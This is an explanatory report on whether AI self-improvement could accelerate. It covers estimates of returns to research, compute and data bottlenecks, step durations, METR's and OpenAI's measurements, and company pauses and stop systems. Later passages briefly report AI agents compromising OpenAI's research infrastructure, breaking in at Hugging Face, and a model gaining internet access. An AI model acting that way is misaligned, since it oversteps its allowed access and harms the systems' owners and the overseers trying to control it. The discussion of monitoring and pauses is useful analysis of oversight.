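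In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 percent of the simulations, and only the capability condition failed in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The rate of efficiency growth matters most. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest growth.

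*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the research. It measures AI capability on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Algorithms have to become roughly 15 percent more efficient to raise the index by one point. If returns to research are 1, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. The paper estimates that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since the arrival of coding agents and is increasing.

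That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The paper assumes that efficiency triples each year, but also lists Ho's estimate of a tenfold increase. If research effort still triples, a tenfold increase implies returns of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent gain would exceed.

### Why more researchers may not help

All the estimates above 1 share a weakness. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and software cannot supply more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its released models. A million AI researchers might produce more proposals than the available chips could test.

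Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the argument with a standard formula from economics. If K is the computing power for research and L is the amount of research labour, total research effort is:

F = [γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

The number γ (gamma) sets the relative weight of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace it. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>. The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows, with computing power fixed and both inputs weighted equally.

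| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can only double research effort. Software progress could then accelerate only if it would also accelerate with constant research effort. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers could then start an explosion without AI.

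Labour alone can fail to sustain progress even without such a ceiling. If σ is 1 and labour and computing have equal weights, labour accounts for only half of the measured returns. Historical returns of 1.4 would then fall to 0.7 once the supply of computing stopped growing.

Ege Erdil, who worked on Epoch AI's estimates for image recognition and chess, is a prominent sceptic of an explosion driven by software alone. Erdil argues that the historical record cannot isolate the effect of research labour, because labour and computing power grew together. If the two complement each other even moderately, a sudden influx of AI researchers would be held back by a shortage of experiments. Larger computers may also have opened up new problems with many easy improvements to find, and research on a fixed stock of chips would lose that source of progress.

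### One set of companies, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing per employee, computing and labor are good substitutes, but if they hardly respond, more of one is of little use without more of the other.

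The basic calculation gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that for every 1 percent that wages rose relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee. By this measure, research labour could easily replace computing power, and a software explosion would be possible.

The alternative calculation counts experiments close to the size of the latest models. Each unit of computing became cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies did not replace these experiments with extra labour, and σ is estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

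Both results are uncertain because the data cover only 27 company-years, and many of the wages and computing prices are estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption keeps the number of possible full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

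The higher estimate is also less stable than it looks. With a different method of calculating computing prices, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes its checks as giving similar results, but a σ below 1 would make computing power and labour complements rather than substitutes. The estimate of 0.89 is too close to 1 for the data to settle which they are.

### Can AI learn more from fewer chips?

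Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts, choose more promising ideas, and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. They could spend more time on prompts and scaffolding, which need little computing power to test.

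Experiments that need less computing help only if small experiments remain informative. Companies normally use better algorithms to train a stronger model on the same chips, so an experiment with the latest model takes as much computing as before. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithmic progress therefore does not change the number of full-size experiments a company can run.

There is some evidence that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to learn from small experiments, such as 1,000 small runs always providing as much information as one full-size run, raises the limit on the supply of information without removing it. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments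 from small ones.

Some improvements also work better in larger models, which makes the historical returns harder to interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Dividing both growth rates by Tadepalli's figure for research staff gives returns of about 1.07 for large models and 0.47 for small ones. Companies in a software explosion would still have large models, so 0.47 is probably too low, but they could no longer gain from making those models larger.

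Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that this could very plausibly block a software explosion. It suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if the computing power for training stopped growing. That would halve the returns, lowering even Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models from 1.9 to about 0.95.

### Running out of useful data

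Forethought is more confident that AI could overcome a shortage of training data. More efficient software often needs less data to reach the same ability, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Data quality is a bigger problem. Companies now improve it by selecting the best human writing and paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI surpassed those experts, it would have to create better examples itself, which would take time and computing power.

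AI might also understand a language model design it invented less well than the current main design, which it learned about from millions of papers, tutorials and programs written by people. No such collection would exist for the new design. AI could write new training material, but Forethought expects the lack of it to slow progress at first.

Forethought argues that these obstacles would delay an explosion but not stop it, because they would slow each step by about the same proportion. In Eth and Davidson's example with returns of 1.71, if every doubling takes 50 percent longer, the first three take 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months instead of 2, 1.5 and 1.1. Progress still accelerates, and the total time for infinitely many doublings rises from 8 months to 12. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

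The argument depends on the burden of creating good data staying about the same from one doubling to the next. In the example, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the burden grew enough to multiply the time by a further 1.4 at every doubling, each would take about 5 percent longer than the one before. Forethought gives reasons to expect a steady burden, but no one has yet measured AI research beyond human ability.

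### Why past returns may not continue

Every historical estimate comes mainly from research led by people. AI systems that do research may be better than people at some parts of the work and worse at others, so doubling their number might not have the same effect as doubling the number of human researchers. Most estimates also count employees without adjusting for skill. New employees may contribute less on average than the early ones did. If so, research input grew more slowly than headcount, and the true returns were higher than estimated.

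Returns must also fall at some point, because a fixed stock of chips can support only so much intelligence. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to lie just above human ability, but they cannot say how quickly returns would decline as AI approached it. The decline could begin early if AI is good at only part of the job. Suppose that two parts of a training process each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing power, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

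The common measure could also miss a source of faster growth. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model based on efficiency describes growth in the amount of AI labour, but not in how intelligent the AI is. An AI that could choose between making itself cheaper and making itself smarter could do at least as well as one that could only make itself cheaper.

Ord treats returns above or below 1 as only limited evidence for or against an explosion, respectively, because measurements over a limited period cannot settle how growth will continue. Most of these estimates are so close to 1 that small errors in the data can change the forecast completely. He recommends also tracking how the returns change over time, and how far and how quickly developers can shorten each cycle of the loop.

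## Measured delays in AI development today

Returns to research help determine whether AI progress would accelerate once AI improves itself, but the pace also depends on how long each step in the self-improvement loop takes. Developers have published durations for some of these steps, though few are for the newest models, because companies rarely reveal how long those took to train.

### From seconds to years

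The quickest improvements change only the software around a model, called its scaffold. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests that an AI could design a better scaffold in seconds. Testing it on real research tasks would take longer, perhaps hours or days.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself but can start from existing weights. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave unusually exact figures in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 reasoning model. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, for about 198 hours (roughly eight days) on 512 chips, and the finished R1 for about 80 hours. During R1-Zero's training, its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent.

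Both versions started from an older model, DeepSeek-V3. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, pre-training V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 54 days. In 2025, Forethought estimated about three months for a new leading model. Pre-training has not clearly gotten shorter since 2024, because companies mostly use better methods to train stronger models in the same time.

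The time spent on safety review has varied much more. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and adjustment. The *Financial Times* reported that by April 2025 the company was giving some testers less than a week to check a new model. Reviews then became stricter again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, acknowledged that the company's new requirements were slowing releases.

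Hardware takes longer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, estimated in 2021 that making a finished chip from an existing design can take up to 26 weeks. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, said in 2024 that it would release a new generation every year instead of every two. Each generation takes more than a year to design, but Nvidia's teams work on several at once.

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. xAI said others had told it to expect 24 months. It saved time by using an empty factory and generating some of its own power with gas turbines. Chip plants have no comparable shortcut. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. A less advanced plant in Japan took about two years and eight months.

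These durations agree with Pesce's figure of three to four years for a chip plant. He adds that the power supply for such plants takes longer, but gives no measurements. The table is ordered roughly from fastest to slowest, although several ranges overlap.

| Step | Time | Source of the figure | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the software around a model | seconds to days | *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026, for the shortest time | faster, because AI writes more of the code |
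| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | days to weeks | DeepSeek, 2025, for the shortest times | unclear, because runs now use far more computing |
| Safety review | days to months | *Financial Times*, 2025 | shorter by 2025, then longer at OpenAI in 2026 |
| Pre-training | two to three months | DeepSeek, 2024; Forethought, 2025 | no clear change |
| Making chips from an existing design | up to six months | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | no clear change |
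| Building a data centre | four months to several years | xAI, 2024, for the shortest time | the fastest projects are much faster |
| Releasing a new generation of chips | one year between releases | Nvidia, 2024 | halved from two years |
| Building a chip plant | about three to four years | TSMC, 2021 to 2024; Pesce, 2026 | no clear change |

The DeepSeek figures show that reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal within days, but not that it could do so indefinitely. R1's reinforcement learning may have brought out abilities that pre-training had already made possible. If so, further rounds would add less and less until DeepSeek trained a new base model, and the time needed for pre-training would again limit the speed of progress.

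### How much of the research AI already does

The best evidence on how much AI contributes to its own development comes from two companies. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated the share of research tasks that the company's coding agents finish without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

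Researchers may have given the agents different tasks in October than in March. The success rate could have risen because researchers learned what agents do well and delegated more of that work to them. OpenAI warned that the figures do not isolate a change in the agents' ability.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code to run and serve models. These gaps matter because the parts of research that AI handles badly take up a growing share of the remaining time.

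OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents across the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. But an agent's running time is a poor measure of what it achieves, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote, and people still decided which research to pursue and when to scale up or release a model.

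OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers value agents highly but don't see them as a replacement for computing power or staff.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR investigated the pace of progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI capability index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

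Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low. METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

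If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half, and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour:

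3² = 9

Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. But the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, software would be improving only 1.8 times as fast, and the same reasoning would give about three times the labour.

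Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, started from a different measurement, Anthropic's report that it merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

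Faster research does not by itself show that the software loop could keep accelerating without more chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) greatly changed his view of how soon AI could fully automate research, but only moderately changed his view of whether progress would then accelerate. A doubling without an obvious shortage of experiments counts against the strictest version of the computing bottleneck. A bottleneck could still appear later, and some better algorithms may work only in larger models. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing during the period METR studied, so the observed pace includes whatever the slow steps contributed.

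The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts mainly because of a similar estimate of one laboratory's speed-up. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, all the authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They are forecasting what will happen if the acceleration continues, and the data on Anthropic cannot settle that question.

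### Why a 3.6-month doubling is not a generation time

METR also tracks the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes for the best models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, by early 2026 the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

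In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues again estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. This is about 32 times the 50 minutes of early 2025, or five doublings in 20 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests a similar pace. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets, but the November estimate shows no sign of one yet.

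It would be easy to conclude that AI now goes around the loop every 3.6 months. But a doubling time combines the length of each trip with the gain it brings:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(gain per generation)

If a developer takes 10.8 months to produce each new model, and each model's time horizon is eight times as long as the last one's, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The doubling time is the same for a developer that takes 1.8 months per model and lengthens the time horizon by 41 percent each time. Both would progress equally fast on METR's chart, but the second could respond to its own discoveries six times as often.

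The chart also combines models from several companies. Suppose three companies each take 10.8 months per model and stagger their releases evenly. If each new model doubles the previous record, the record doubles every 3.6 months, even though each company takes at least three times as long to complete its own loop. The doubling time therefore doesn't measure how long any one company waits between an idea and the better AI that results from it.

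Release dates are misleading in another way, because a new model often reuses an old one's pre-training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o. They needed more reinforcement learning and new ways of using computing power, but not a full new pre-training run for each model. GPT-5.5, by contrast, was the result of two years of research, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Decoder suggested that it could become the base for another series of reasoning models.

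Companies also use models internally before they release them, so a model can start contributing to research before the public knows it exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. Measuring from one release to the next can make the loop look slower than it is if the company delays a launch, or faster if it releases several versions of the same base model.

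The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the speed of research. Even perfect reliability on the tested tasks would not shorten a training run.

### Delays that people choose

Some delays come from physical work, such as building a chip plant, installing its machines and taking silicon wafers through hundreds of manufacturing steps. Money and better planning can shorten this work, as xAI's data centre showed, but an executive's decision cannot eliminate it. A safety review or a pause is different because the company that imposed it can lift it the same day.

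Pre-training falls between the two. The calculations take time, but the developer chooses how large a model to train and how many chips to use. A company in a hurry could train a smaller model in weeks. Pesce overlooks this choice in treating training time as fixed.

OpenAI chose to delay its own work several times in 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for more caution. One was the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have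 critical abilities in cyberattacks.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research systems. According to the company's data, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, but the amount used by other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

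Unlike a control rod, which removes neutrons from the reaction, this restriction mostly moved computing power to other models. It may still have reduced the danger, because those models were less capable. Whether it slowed the software loop depends on what researchers learned from them and could later apply to Astra. OpenAI likewise suggested that debates about slowing AI should also consider what companies do with the computing power they free up.

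OpenAI stopped again for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, this time suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about eight days, so a delay of this length can exceed a whole cycle of reinforcement learning, but it adds only a little to a three-month pre-training run.

The company has since made some delays permanent. It now reviews each model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it to the public. The first review matters more for self-improvement, because a model can speed up research as soon as employees can use it, even before its public release.

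OpenAI also built a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a controller's response time, not a delay inside the loop. By Stein's rule, growth that doubles every 3.6 months calls for a response within about 16 days, which is far longer than 35 seconds.

But the 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives. Someone first has to notice a problem and decide to act, much as the AP1000's instruments need most of a second before its control rods start to fall. Automatic monitoring can shorten this first delay. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), OpenAI's monitors automatically stop a job if they detect that a model has reached the internet. An agent can do harm within minutes, long before its abilities have measurably improved, so a system fast enough to control the growth of AI may still be too slow to prevent an attack.

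Voluntary delays last only if everyone keeps choosing them. Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (September 2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules would address a weakness of a voluntary slowdown, since a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

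### Models that learn after release

Most of today's models can store notes in a file and read them later, but their weights stay the same until a developer trains them again. A model capable of continual learning would keep updating its weights as it worked, so it could use a discovery without waiting for the next training run.

Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a small-scale version in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote study material about it, and trained on that material. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach it which kinds of material worked best. The model then answered 47 percent of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5 percent when it trained on the passage alone.

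Testing one piece of study material took 30 to 45 seconds, compared with months for a new pre-training run. But the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is one reason developers do not let their models learn continuously from whatever they encounter. In 2026, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher who helped build GPT-5.5, still listed continual learning among the big unsolved problems in AI.

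Continual learning could remove the wait for retraining, as Pesce expects, but only for facts and skills that a model can add to its existing weights. A discovery that requires a larger network or a different design would still need a new model. In the two-path model, continual learning would move some of the return from the slow path to the fast one. The danger would depend on whether that part was large enough for the fast path to sustain growth by itself.

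It would also weaken some of the chosen delays. A safety review examines a model at one moment. If the weights change every day, the model staff use next month won't be quite the one that passed. Reviewers would have to limit what the model may learn, test it continually, or save a checked version they could return to.

### Research can move faster than its effects

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that a different kind of delay is important. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on those abilities. A hospital may need to change its procedures, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before a better model improves its care.

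This argument is about society and is compatible with very fast AI research. A laboratory can give a new model to its own researchers long before hospitals or courts have adopted the previous one. Slow adoption elsewhere would not slow the software loop, except by reducing the money available for chips. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it would end in superintelligence.

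Human delays can enter the research loop too. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and research includes both kinds of task. An agent can check whether code runs, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a related dispute about how AI would learn the skills that are harder to check. The researcher Tom Reed argues that much of the needed knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every TSMC employee recorded and explained their work, Reed expects that collecting enough data would take months and that the first attempt to use it would fail. He thinks such setbacks could add several years to a takeoff.

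Davidson is more optimistic in the same article and expects the billions that companies spend on data to overcome the shortage. He also thinks AI could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, as people do. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, vastly less than Waymo needed to train its self-driving cars.

Self-driving cars also illustrate the sceptics' case. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. The cars also learned through repeated trials, but this took decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. AI research probably lies between these cases. An experiment with a small model is cheap and safe to repeat, but a full-size training run is expensive, and the latest incidents have made companies more careful about what happens during one.

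### What companies do not publish

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, including data on pre-training and reinforcement learning. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz says the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore know that METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but they cannot check its reasons.

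This also affects how well the public can judge whether a company has passed its own safety thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (February 2026) had no specific redactions to report, but Anthropic's conclusions still rested heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey that the public could not examine in full.

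OpenAI has proposed that all leading companies publish signs of AI-driven self-improvement. Its own reports cover how much researchers use agents, how often the agents succeed, and how many experiments the company runs. These figures help to show how much AI contributes to each cycle of self-improvement, but they don't measure how long a cycle takes.

Ord has proposed that leading companies report their generation times, which would fill that gap. For the same doubling time, rare, large improvements leave much more time to inspect each new model than frequent, small ones. Regular reports would also show whether generation times were getting shorter and whether they had begun to level off at some minimum.

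Companies would need a common definition of generation time. The length of a training run leaves out preparation and testing, and the interval between product launches can leave out models used internally. A more useful measure would run from when a new model begins helping with research to when a successor it helped build takes over the same work. If reinforcement learning and pre-training have separate cycles, companies would have to report each one separately, since an average would hide the faster cycle. They would also have to report how much each cycle improved the AI's ability to do research, because a short generation time alone does not show that the loop can sustain itself.
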